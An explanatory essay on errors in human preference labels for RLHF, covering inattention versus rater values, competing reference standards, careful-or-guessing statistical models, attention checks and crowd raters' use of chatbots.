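# Inattention and Rater Values as Sources of Error in Human Preference Labels

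## What counts as an error in a preference label

A preference label is a person's record of which of two AI responses is better. Companies that build chat models collect many such labels and train on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the labels, called raters, may be crowd workers, contractors, experts or ordinary users, and they often disagree. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the method's flaws in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The agreement rates they collected from three well-known projects were between 63% and 77%, where coin-flipping would give 50%.

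One common explanation for errors in preference labels is that raters do not pay enough attention. Another is that they hold different values and label accordingly. More time and better pay might help a careless rater, but would do little to change the labels of one who means what they say. Nobody can test either explanation without first deciding what makes a label wrong, and that is also disputed.

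### From a label to a chat model

The modern method of learning from preference labels dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. One neural network learned to predict their choices, and a second learned to behave in ways the first scored highly.

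*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per ranking. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that its responses received higher numbers. The reward model stands in for the raters at that stage, so it can pass on their mistakes. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second label to check the first against.

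For example, a user might ask whether the minimum wage should go up. Response A sets out the main arguments on each side without taking a side. Response B presents the same facts and argues that it should go up. Both are accurate. A rater who clicks B adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice.

To turn such rows into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

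$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, given the prompt x, is σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)). Here r(x,A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,winner) − r(x,loser)). Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

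The formula assumes that all raters share one scale. Suppose 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the balanced answer, over B, the argued one. Under Bradley-Terry, all 100 faced the same one-point gap and had the same 73% chance of choosing A, and the 27 who chose B did so by chance. But the count would be the same if 73 people firmly wanted A and 27 firmly wanted B. For this pair, the formula fits both cases equally well and assigns the same gap. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explicitly states the assumption that all raters are identical and the noise is the same everywhere. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between raters as one way real data violate the model, along with cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem, because when raters differ, even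 an infinite sample may not rank responses by how much they benefit people on average, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9σ(gap) + 0.05. On a pair where one clip is obviously better, the plain formula predicts almost no mistakes and the adjusted one predicts 5%. This adjustment accounts for raters' occasional slips but not for differences in what they want.

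### Inattention, values and the other candidates

Inattention means labeling an item without processing it properly, because of low effort, haste, fatigue or distraction. It includes satisficing, survey researchers' term for settling on the first answer that seems acceptable. Rater values are stable moral, political or cultural commitments that move a person's labels in a predictable direction, and ideology is the political part of them. After a slow second reading, a rater would quite often change a label that came from inattention but would stand by one that came from values, and other people with the same commitments would tend to agree with it.

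Casper and colleagues distinguished inattention from rater values in their 2023 survey. They list mistakes from "limited time, attention, or care" under the difficulty of good oversight, and note that raters paid per example have a reason to cut corners. They list evaluators with "harmful biases and opinions" separately, under humans who pursue the wrong goals. They consider both problems tractable, and recommend better working conditions and quality checks for carelessness, and selection and training for harmful opinions. They return to differences between raters when discussing reward models, where they argue that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, a problem they class as fundamental. So a rater with unusual politics could be someone to screen out or someone the method fails to represent, depending on what the labels are for.

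The line between inattention and values is also less clean than two headings suggest. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here β is the difficulty of item j, ρ is the stable tendency of rater i, and σ is whatever varies from one occasion t to the next (unrelated to the logistic function above). Fatigue and distraction belong in σ. Ideological bias belongs in ρ, but so does habitual carelessness. Showing that a rater's errors are stable therefore does not prove that values cause them.

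Preference labels have other possible sources of error besides inattention and rater values. An item may be ambiguous, like Chew and colleagues' sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks. Instructions may be vague, for instance about whether a short answer beats a thorough one, so raters interpret them differently. A rater may lack the expertise to see what is wrong with a response. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. A rater may also have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ambiguity, fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreement about values without ranking them. There is little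 doubt that all of these occur, but it is harder to establish how large each one is.

### Four reference standards

Calling a label wrong means comparing it with a standard. The four main candidates are the rater's own considered view, a population's view, written instructions, and the facts.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgement. Under this definition, liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of a political text differently are not noisy if each applies a consistent standard.

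Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured errors of this kind in *VariErr NLI*, though on a different task from preference labelling. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later they reviewed everyone's explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By that test, 37.6% of the items contained an error. When the other annotators' judgments were used instead, the figure for the same labels was 51.6%. Haste probably doesn't explain most of these errors, because the annotators were master's students in computational linguistics plus the paper's first author, and they had spent about three minutes on each item. Some of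 the reversals may not reflect errors either, because the annotators had just read their colleagues' explanations and may have changed their minds.

If the standard is a population's view, the labels should reflect the people the model will serve. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue for this standard wherever end users need to agree with a model's decisions. They would keep disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and remove disagreement that comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines. A sincere minority label is then part of the data, and it counts as an error only if the developer reduces the population to its majority view. The sample itself can still be unrepresentative. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, did not represent the people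 the model would affect.

Written instructions work differently, since they ask raters to set their own views aside. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive labelling, as opposed to descriptive labelling, where raters give their personal opinion. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Annotators who said whether they personally found a post hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, while those who applied detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. A third group, given only a short definition of hate speech, agreed 72.5% of the time, no more than the personal opinion group. Random assignment should have spread careless people evenly over the groups, so carelessness alone can hardly explain the low agreement in the first group, unless the long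 guidelines also made people read more carefully, which the design does not rule out. Rules for labelling hate speech are probably easier to write than rules for judging which response is better.

Instructions to raters can also change between tasks. InstructGPT's contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A label in favour of a helpful but slightly untruthful response could therefore be correct in the first task and wrong in the second, even if the same rater took the same care both times. Developers now publish standards for the model itself, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. But labs normally keep their detailed instructions to raters private, according to Lambert's RLHF lecture *On “Preferences”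 and Preference Data*. Lambert also considers it an open question whether raters follow those instructions or their own values.

The remaining standard is whether a label agrees with the facts. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, a scan either shows a tumour or does not, however the radiologists vote. This standard applies to preference labels whenever a response makes a claim that someone could check, and raters do fall short of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The standard does not apply to questions such as which of two poems is better.

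The standards can conflict sharply. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who wrote strict rules for sorting television programmes by violence. The coders agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

### Two labels, one click

In the minimum wage example, suppose the developer's instructions tell raters to prefer the response that doesn't take sides on contested political questions, and suppose two thirds of the model's future users would also prefer that response. Two raters choose B. The first is in a hurry and picks B because it sounds more confident, but she would have chosen A if she had read both responses. The second reads both carefully. He disagrees with the developer's policy of neutrality, thinks the case for a higher minimum wage is clear, and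 believes a helpful answer should make it, so he would choose B again next month.

| Reference standard | B, clicked in haste | B, clicked with care by the dissenting rater |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own considered view | Error | No error |
| The population's view | Error against the majority; also a false record of what this person wants | Error against the majority, but a true record of a minority view |
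| The written instructions | Error | Error |
| The facts | No verdict, since both responses are accurate | No verdict, since both responses are accurate |

A label that breaks the instructions because the rater hurried and one that breaks them because of the rater's values leave identical rows in the dataset. A developer who audits them against the instructions will count two errors and may well attribute both to carelessness. Giving raters more time per item would then correct the hasty label but not the other. Hiring raters for agreement has a similar problem. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Such a test can reject both careless applicants and dissenting ones without distinguishing between them.

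Haste does not guarantee an error, either. If the hurried rater had happened to click A, her label would have matched her own view, the majority's view and the instructions. Someone who clicks at random between two responses is right half the time by any standard that picks a winner. Whether a label is an error depends on how it compares with a standard, not on how attentive the rater was, so counting hasty labels does not measure the number of errors.

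A careful rater's label is harder to classify. Two people could agree on every fact about him, including what he read, how long he took and what he would say if asked again, and still disagree about whether his label is an error, because one compares it with the developer's instructions and the other with the rater's own judgement. More data about raters will not settle the disagreement, because it is about a choice of whose view the model should follow. Ouyang and colleagues were fairly frank about making such a choice. They wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors and, through the instructions, to their own as researchers, and they did not claim that either group was the right source of preferences.

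## How a statistical model can tell careless raters from divided ones

Whether a rater was paying attention is a question of fact, unlike whose view a model should follow. Statisticians can estimate how much carelessness and how much sincere disagreement a set of labels contains when several people label the same items and each person labels some items twice, because the two produce different patterns in the labels. A single label is not enough to tell them apart, and neither is the rate at which raters agree, since both lower that rate.

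### Splitting the error into parts

Chew and colleagues divide a label's error into item difficulty, the rater's stable tendency, and noise that varies by occasion. For tasks where people can reasonably differ, they add a fourth term for a rater's settled reading of a particular item. For example, one person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never, and neither is making a mistake. Political values that affect only some items fit this term better than they fit a general tendency to err.

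To see how large the parts are, Chew and colleagues analysed VariErr, the sentence-pair dataset whose four annotators later judged everyone's explanations. They used mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each item and each rater an adjustment to the odds of some outcome and estimates how widely the adjustments spread. A variance of zero for raters would mean that all raters were equally error-prone. They ran the analysis for three outcomes:

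| Outcome | Variance between items | Variance between raters | Other variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 between two ways of scoring the error |
| The rater later rejects their own explanation | 0.00 | 1.41 | None estimated |
| A judge accepts an explanation | 0.94 | 1.16 as judges, 0.02 as authors | 0.23 between particular author-judge pairs |

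In the same set of labels, errors cluster on certain items when measured against the consensus, but on certain raters when measured against each rater's own later view. The apparent main source of error therefore depends on the reference standard. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items, but the odds that raters later rejected their own explanation were only 0.68 times as high. Raters were, if anything, more likely to stand by their answers on the items that divided them. The ninefold figure is partly circular, though, because an item counted as ambiguous when the annotators had accepted more than one label for it.

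Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in VariErr comes more from stable differences between people than from a shared difficulty with certain items. That may be right, but the figure of 1.41 is based on only four people. It may also reflect how harshly each person judged explanations, including their own, rather than how they labeled. When the author and the judge of an explanation could be different people, raters hardly differed as authors (0.02) but differed a great deal as judges (1.16). The variance between pairs also doesn't show that certain annotators share values. Chew and colleagues note that two people could side with each other because they use the same rule of thumb or have the same expertise.

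The figure of 0.05 can't show whether lapses of attention are rare, because no annotator labelled an item twice. Chew and colleagues scored each label in two ways, one of which took into account the rater's later verdict on the explanation, and treated the two scores as repeated trials. Any real lapses are hidden in the chance variation that every logistic regression contains, which has a fixed variance of about 3.29. When this is included in the total, most of the variation has no identified source. Items account for about 14% of the total in the first row of the table, and raters for about 30% in the second.

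A simpler calculation by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who built the dataset, also suggests a mixture. The annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. Dropping the ones they rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors the annotators acknowledged therefore explain part of the disagreement, but much remains. The remainder is probably larger than usual because the items came from a collection of sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

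### The careful-or-guessing model

Measuring attention takes real repeats. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose a model of preference labelling that shows what repeats can reveal. On each pair of responses, a rater is careful with probability a and otherwise flips a coin. A careful rater prefers response A with probability p, which can be read as the share of careful raters who prefer A. The chance that any one label favours A is then

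$$q = ap + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a(2p-1)}{2}$$

This expression depends on attention and opinion only through the product a(2p − 1), so a developer who collects one label per rater can estimate the product very precisely and still not know whether raters are careless or divided.

Repeats can separate them. The two formulas that follow are original arithmetic based on the model and do not appear in Liu and colleagues' paper. Two raters agree when both choose A or both choose B, so

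$$\text{between-rater agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a^2(2p-1)^2}{2}$$

Now suppose one rater sees the same pair twice. Assume that careful answers never change, and that being careful the first time makes the rater no more or less likely to be careful the second time. With probability a² the rater is careful both times and gives the same answer. Otherwise at least one answer is a coin flip, and the two match half the time. So

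$$\text{within-rater agreement} = a^2 + \frac{1-a^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a^2}{2}$$

Within-rater agreement does not depend on the share p, because a rater in the minority is as consistent as one in the majority. We can therefore calculate a from within-rater agreement, then use a and between-rater agreement to calculate p.

Take a between-rater agreement of 63%, the lowest of the three project figures in Casper and colleagues' survey. On its own it fits very different groups of raters:

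| Share of items rated carefully | Split among careful raters | Between-rater agreement | Within-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 75 to 25 | 63% | 100% |
| About 77% | About 83 to 17 | 63% | 80% |
| About 51% | Unanimous | 63% | 63% |

The top row describes attentive raters who disagree, and the bottom row describes raters who all have the same opinion but guess on about half the items. If raters gave the same answer to repeated items 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), a would be about 0.77, and both explanations would be partly true. The 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed could not by itself lower agreement between raters to 63%, because raters with the same opinion who guessed that often would still agree about 90% of the time.

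The estimate depends on why people guess. Liu and colleagues assume that a rater either judges a pair carefully both times or guesses both times. If opinions are steady, within-rater agreement is then 1/2 + a/2, where a is the share of pairs that raters judge carefully. Under this assumption, a repeat rate of 80% means that raters are careful on only 60% of pairs and split about 92 to 8 when they are. This fits a rater who skips every long answer about tax law, while independent lapses are more plausible for one who was briefly distracted. Real raters probably do some of both, so even an exact repeat rate is consistent with a range of splits.

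An average agreement rate can also hide differences between items. If careful raters were unanimous on 26% of the items and evenly divided on the other 74%, two raters would agree 63% of the time on average, about the same as if every item had a 75 to 25 split. Telling these cases apart requires several labels per item, and developers often collect only one.

Checking a rater against an expert is the more common method, but it works poorly when the expert may legitimately disagree. Liu and colleagues, who want to tie raters' pay to their consistency, calculated that for three of the four public preference datasets they studied, a developer would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater to distinguish raters who are always careful from those who fall short. That estimate was optimistic because it assumed that the population's split on every pair was already known. Most pairs in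 those datasets were close calls, on which a careful label looks much like a coin flip. Having raters label the same pair again avoids this problem because it compares raters with themselves, provided that careful raters seldom change their minds.

### What a majority vote does in each case

A common response to noisy labels is to collect several per item and keep the majority choice. In all three rows of the table above, a single label favours A about 75% of the time. A wins the majority vote about 90% of the time with five raters and more than 99% of the time with 25.

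If all raters would choose A on reflection but often guess, a majority vote raises the share of correct labels from about 75% to 90%. If raters are attentive but a quarter of them sincerely prefer B, the vote still produces 90% A labels, but it corrects no mistakes and removes most of the evidence of disagreement from the dataset. A developer would see the same shift toward A in both cases. Developers who want the majority's view get it more reliably either way, while those who want to know how opinion is distributed lose that information.

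### Looking for camps

Developers without repeat labels can still look at which raters agree with each other. An earlier version of the careful-or-guessing model comes from anthropology, where fieldworkers often don't know the right answers to their own questions. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, assume that an informant either knows the answer or guesses, and they estimate each person's knowledge from how often that person agrees with the others. Their method requires a single answer key for the whole group, so no two people should disagree more often than chance. When some pairs do, Romney and colleagues conclude that the model does not apply. One possible reason is that the informants do not share a common body of knowledge.

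Agreement between pairs of raters can help distinguish careless raters from divided ones. Someone who guesses agrees with everybody about half the time. Two careful raters from opposite political camps might agree on almost none of the items that divide those camps, which guessing would not produce. The test works only if the same raters consistently side together. If a different quarter of the raters dissents on each item, every pair agrees about 63% of the time, and the pattern looks just like guessing. In that case, only having raters label the same items again would reveal that the dissent was sincere.

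Romney and colleagues also describe a study in which the anthropologist Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. The informants who agreed most with others were also the most consistent when he asked them again. The model predicts this pattern when a shared answer exists and people differ in how often they know it. A careful but divided group would not show the pattern, because even the dissenters would repeat their answers reliably.

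Later models allow more than one set of correct answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of cultural consensus theory, from anthropology, that allows several consensus truths. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model for data labelling that estimates a separate true label on every item for each known group of raters, such as an age group, together with each rater's individual rate of guessing. On simulated data with 150 raters, a 20% minority and five labels per item, its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes one true label per item.

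The method needs many labels per item to recover the views of small groups. When the simulated raters guessed on 10% of items on average, five labels per item were enough to recover the views of a minority making up 30% of raters with 92% accuracy. For a minority of 10%, even 15 labels per item did not reach that accuracy. The model also overestimated disagreement between groups when there was very little, which could lead a developer to mistake carelessness for a difference in values. It treats any disagreement within a group as noise, so its results depend on choosing groups that differ. When Ivey and colleagues used the model to prepare real training data, the resulting classifiers were better at predicting each group's politeness ratings but not significantly better at predicting offensiveness ratings.

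### Where the model goes wrong

All these estimates assume that guesses are random and careful answers are stable. Repeated items can mislead if, for example, a rater who guessed the first time recognises the pair and gives the same answer to seem consistent. The unanimous raters who guess on half the items should agree with themselves 63% of the time, but if they remembered and repeated just under half of their earlier answers, the figure would rise to 80%. A developer using the formulas would then overestimate their attention and wrongly infer a dissenting minority of 17%.

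Careless raters may also have stable habits. A rater who always clicks the response on the left will agree with themselves every time if the layout stays the same. Swapping the two responses when the pair is shown again exposes the habit, because agreement falls to zero, below the 50% expected from coin flips. Other fixed habits are harder to catch. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which earlier quality checks had flagged 19 of 123 and 40 of 207 raters as spammers. Most of the flagged raters labeled much like everyone else. The minority who stood out gave unusually uniform answers rather than random ones.

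This is a serious problem for methods that identify careless raters by their disagreement with others. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, such filters caught random clickers fairly well but missed raters who always gave the most common answer, which often matched other people's. On the real data, the filters often removed sincere dissenters and kept spammers. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average label away from that of the genuine raters. The quality checks were fallible, and neither dataset consisted of pairwise preference labels. Even so, the results are evidence against treating low agreement as proof of carelessness. They also suggest that the *NUTMEG* simulations somewhat favoured the model, because the simulated spammers answered at random, as the model assumes.

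Shared shortcuts cause a different error. Suppose careful raters split evenly between a long response and a short one, while hurried raters always choose the long one, and each rater hurries half the time. Three quarters of all labels then favour the long response. Between-rater agreement is 62.5% and within-rater agreement is 75%. From those figures, the formulas give estimates that raters are careful 71% of the time and prefer the long response by 85 to 15. In fact, careful raters are evenly divided, and the majority comes entirely from haste. Collecting more labels or repeats would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

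The remaining difficulty is that attentive people can change their minds. Liu and colleagues allow for this with a number δ, the chance that a careful rater's second answer is no better than a coin flip. Within-rater agreement in their version is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Attention and stability are now multiplied together, much as attention and opinion were before. A repeat rate of 80% fits people with steady opinions who guess on 40% of the items equally as well as people who read everything but have no firm opinion on 40% of the items. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for a fully committed rater, which is plausible when one response is clearly better but less so when the two are nearly equal.

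Researchers who build statistical models of people's choices have argued over a related problem, which is whether taste, meaning what people care about, can be separated from scale, meaning how strongly their choices respond to any difference. Someone with a very low scale chooses almost at random. *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* accepts that scale varies between people but argues that attempts to disentangle it from taste are misguided. Separating them is hard because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who sees a two-point gap between responses but reacts to it half as strongly will choose the better one 73% of the time, the same as a rater who sees a one-point gap and reacts normally. To tell these raters apart, a developer needs evidence about attention from outside the preference labels, such as reading times, questions with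 known answers, or an experiment that changes how hard people try.

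## What attention checks and timing records show

Survey researchers have looked for outside evidence of attention for decades. People who fill in questionnaires for a small payment have much the same reasons to hurry as people who compare chatbot responses. Much of the survey research builds on a theory that the psychologist Jon Krosnick published in 1991. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgement and match that judgement to one of the options. Someone who is tired or bored may do all four less thoroughly, which Krosnick called weak satisficing, or may skip the recall and the judgement and pick whatever looks reasonable, which is strong satisficing. People satisfice more when the task is hard, and less when they are able and motivated to do it properly.

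On this account, attention varies with the item as well as with the person. The same rater may read two short replies about cooking pasta and skim two 600-word replies about pension law. The theory also predicts which shortcuts people will take. Krosnick described them for surveys, and the right-hand column below extends them to preference labels:

| Shortcut in surveys | Likely counterpart in preference labelling |
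|---|---|
| Taking the first option that seems reasonable | Choosing the response on the left if it looks fine |
| Agreeing with whatever the question asserts | Choosing the response that agrees with the user |
| Endorsing the status quo | Choosing the more conventional response |
| Giving different things the same rating | Scoring nearly every response 5 out of 7 |
| Saying "don't know" | Clicking "tie", where the interface allows it |
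| Answering at random | Clicking either response at random |

Choosing by length is a form of weak satisficing. A rater who lacks the energy to check which response is more accurate can still see which is longer, and may take length as a sign of thoroughness.

Of the shortcuts raters take, only random clicking produces labels like the coin flips in the careful-or-guessing model. Most of the others bias labels in a consistent direction, and some, such as habitually picking the conventional response, can be mistaken for the rater's values.

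### How the checks work

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced a survey question that looks like the others but tells the reader to ignore the answer options and do something else, such as click on the title. Anyone who skips the text and picks an option fails. Many surveys now use shorter versions. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) describes several, including "Please mark strongly agree for this question" and a request to type the number 1 in two blanks. In preference labelling, the equivalent is a sentence added to the prompt that tells the rater which response to select. With only two buttons, a rater who clicks at random passes such a check half the time.

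Speed cut-offs flag answers that came too quickly. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) set a minimum time for each section of its pilot survey, displayed a warning when someone answered too fast, and told participants that they would lose their pay for implausibly quick work. For preference labels, a developer could base the minimum on the length of the text. Two 300-word responses take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who submits a label after 15 seconds can't have read both in full. The label may still be correct, for instance if one response is plainly harmful from its first line. A slow label is even weaker evidence of attention, since the rater may have been away from the screen.

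A consistency trap asks for the same thing twice. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (2025) added a close paraphrase of every item to an eight-item questionnaire about phone use, then correlated each person's answers to the two versions. MTurk is Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Repeating items catches random answers but can miss fixed habits, such as always choosing the same option.

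### Who fails, and how often

Oppenheimer and colleagues first tried their check on paper. Of 87 students with no particular interest in psychology, 28.7% failed. The rate was 17.5% among 336 students considering a degree in the subject, and 14.0% among 57 uninterested students who had a supervisor in the room. Both differences fit the theory's claim about motivation. In a later computer-based study of 213 people, 46% failed. Those who failed took 153 seconds on average, compared with 191 for those who passed, although reading the check properly accounts for about 25 seconds of the difference. The two groups gave almost identical answers when asked how motivated they were, so asking raters whether they are trying probably doesn't help much.

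The same study helps show whether odd answers come from inattention or from real differences in taste. Participants imagined a hot day on the beach and stated the most they would pay for a can of soda. Some read that it would come from a run-down grocery store and others that it would come from a fancy resort, and the two versions differed by a few words. People who passed the check offered about a dollar more for the resort's soda, while people who failed showed no significant difference. Those who failed might have missed the words, or they might not have cared where their soda came from. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore ran the study again with 144 new participants, put the check at the start, and made everyone who failed it (35%) try again until they passed. The people who had initially failed then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, about the same gap as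 among people who passed on the first try.

That result suggests inattention, but not conclusively. The comparison is between two separate samples, and in the first study the difference between those who passed and those who failed was not itself statistically significant. Sensitivity to price cues, which nearly everyone has, is also much easier to recover than agreement on a political question.

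Estimates of careless responding in psychology range from 3.5% to 46%, depending on the study and the method, so no single figure applies to raters in general. Recent comparisons suggest that failure rates depend heavily on where participants are recruited. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025), participants from four platforms each faced three attention checks. Those from MTurk failed about 24% of the checks, compared with 21% for Qualtrics, 16% for Pollfish and 7% for Prolific. More people failed the instructed check than the two bogus items, which are questions with an obviously absurd answer. The instructed check may be harder, but it also came in the last block of the survey, when people had had time to get tired.

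Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They found that companies that maintain their own panels supplied better human data on nearly every measure than marketplaces that aggregate other companies' panels. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported that Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, so the company has a stake in that conclusion. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, also found high quality on some platforms but not others. They recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only the people who did well.

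Selecting for attention can conflict with selecting for representativeness. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026), which covers 13,053 people, the samples that used demographic quotas matched the population more closely, including in attitudes, but their members often answered less carefully. A developer who uses the population's view as the reference standard may therefore have to accept more careless answers to get a representative mix of raters. However, two attention checks early in the survey improved the quality of the answers without making the samples less representative.

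Checks may also change the behaviour they measure. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, note earlier evidence that people reason more systematically after seeing an instructed check. However, seeing a check first did not make people less susceptible to the question context effects they tested. A developer who adds checks may get somewhat more careful labels, but will know less about how raters behave without them.

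### Raters who ask a chatbot

All of these methods assume that a careless rater gives careless answers. But a rater can now paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The label may look careful even though the rater never judged the responses.

How often workers use AI to answer depends heavily on the platform and the task. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used it at least weekly, by time to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions. About 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. Their true rate of AI use may be higher, because three quarters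 of them also used other AI services whose records the study did not collect. However, weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed set, which is also the format of a preference label. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers screens only open-ended questions. Workers also risked little by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 reviewed cases in which the instructions explicitly prohibited AI.

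Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded what participants copied and pasted during a short survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk as likely AI users, although both platforms had the same entry requirements. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evidently AI-mediated answers in up to 45% of submissions. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported AI use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. Comparing long responses is also text-heavy, so the 1% average across all kinds of Prolific studies may be too low for preference labelling.

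Speed cut-offs do not catch suspected AI users. In Xu and Malkin's survey, they took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that they rushed. An ordinary comprehension question worked better. Of the suspected AI users, 67.4% answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They attribute this to people using AI for the written answers but clicking through the multiple-choice questions themselves without much thought.

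Software agents that complete surveys unaided are a harder problem, since Lin concludes that they can pass nearly all conventional checks. Researchers disagree about how common they are. Gordon and colleagues detected agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or fewer elsewhere, and thought the ones they caught looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), between 6% and 41% of participants failed AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, while the same tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of people who took them in person. The two studies used different tests, and Gordon and colleagues relied on Prolific's, which outside researchers can't examine.

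A rater who delegates every comparison to a chatbot would also distort the estimates from repeated items. The chatbot would probably give much the same verdict the second time, so the formulas would count the rater as attentive. Several raters who used the same chatbot would agree with one another and could look like a group with shared values, although their labels would record the chatbot's preferences.

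### Golden questions hidden among safety comparisons

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys, but Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested attention checks on preference labelling itself in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They write that companies currently rely on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. They studied golden questions instead, which are items with known answers that a developer places among ordinary ones. They argue that a good golden question should have a nearly certain answer, because otherwise a wrong answer could be a sincere opinion, and that it should look like the other items, because otherwise raters can spot it and concentrate only there.

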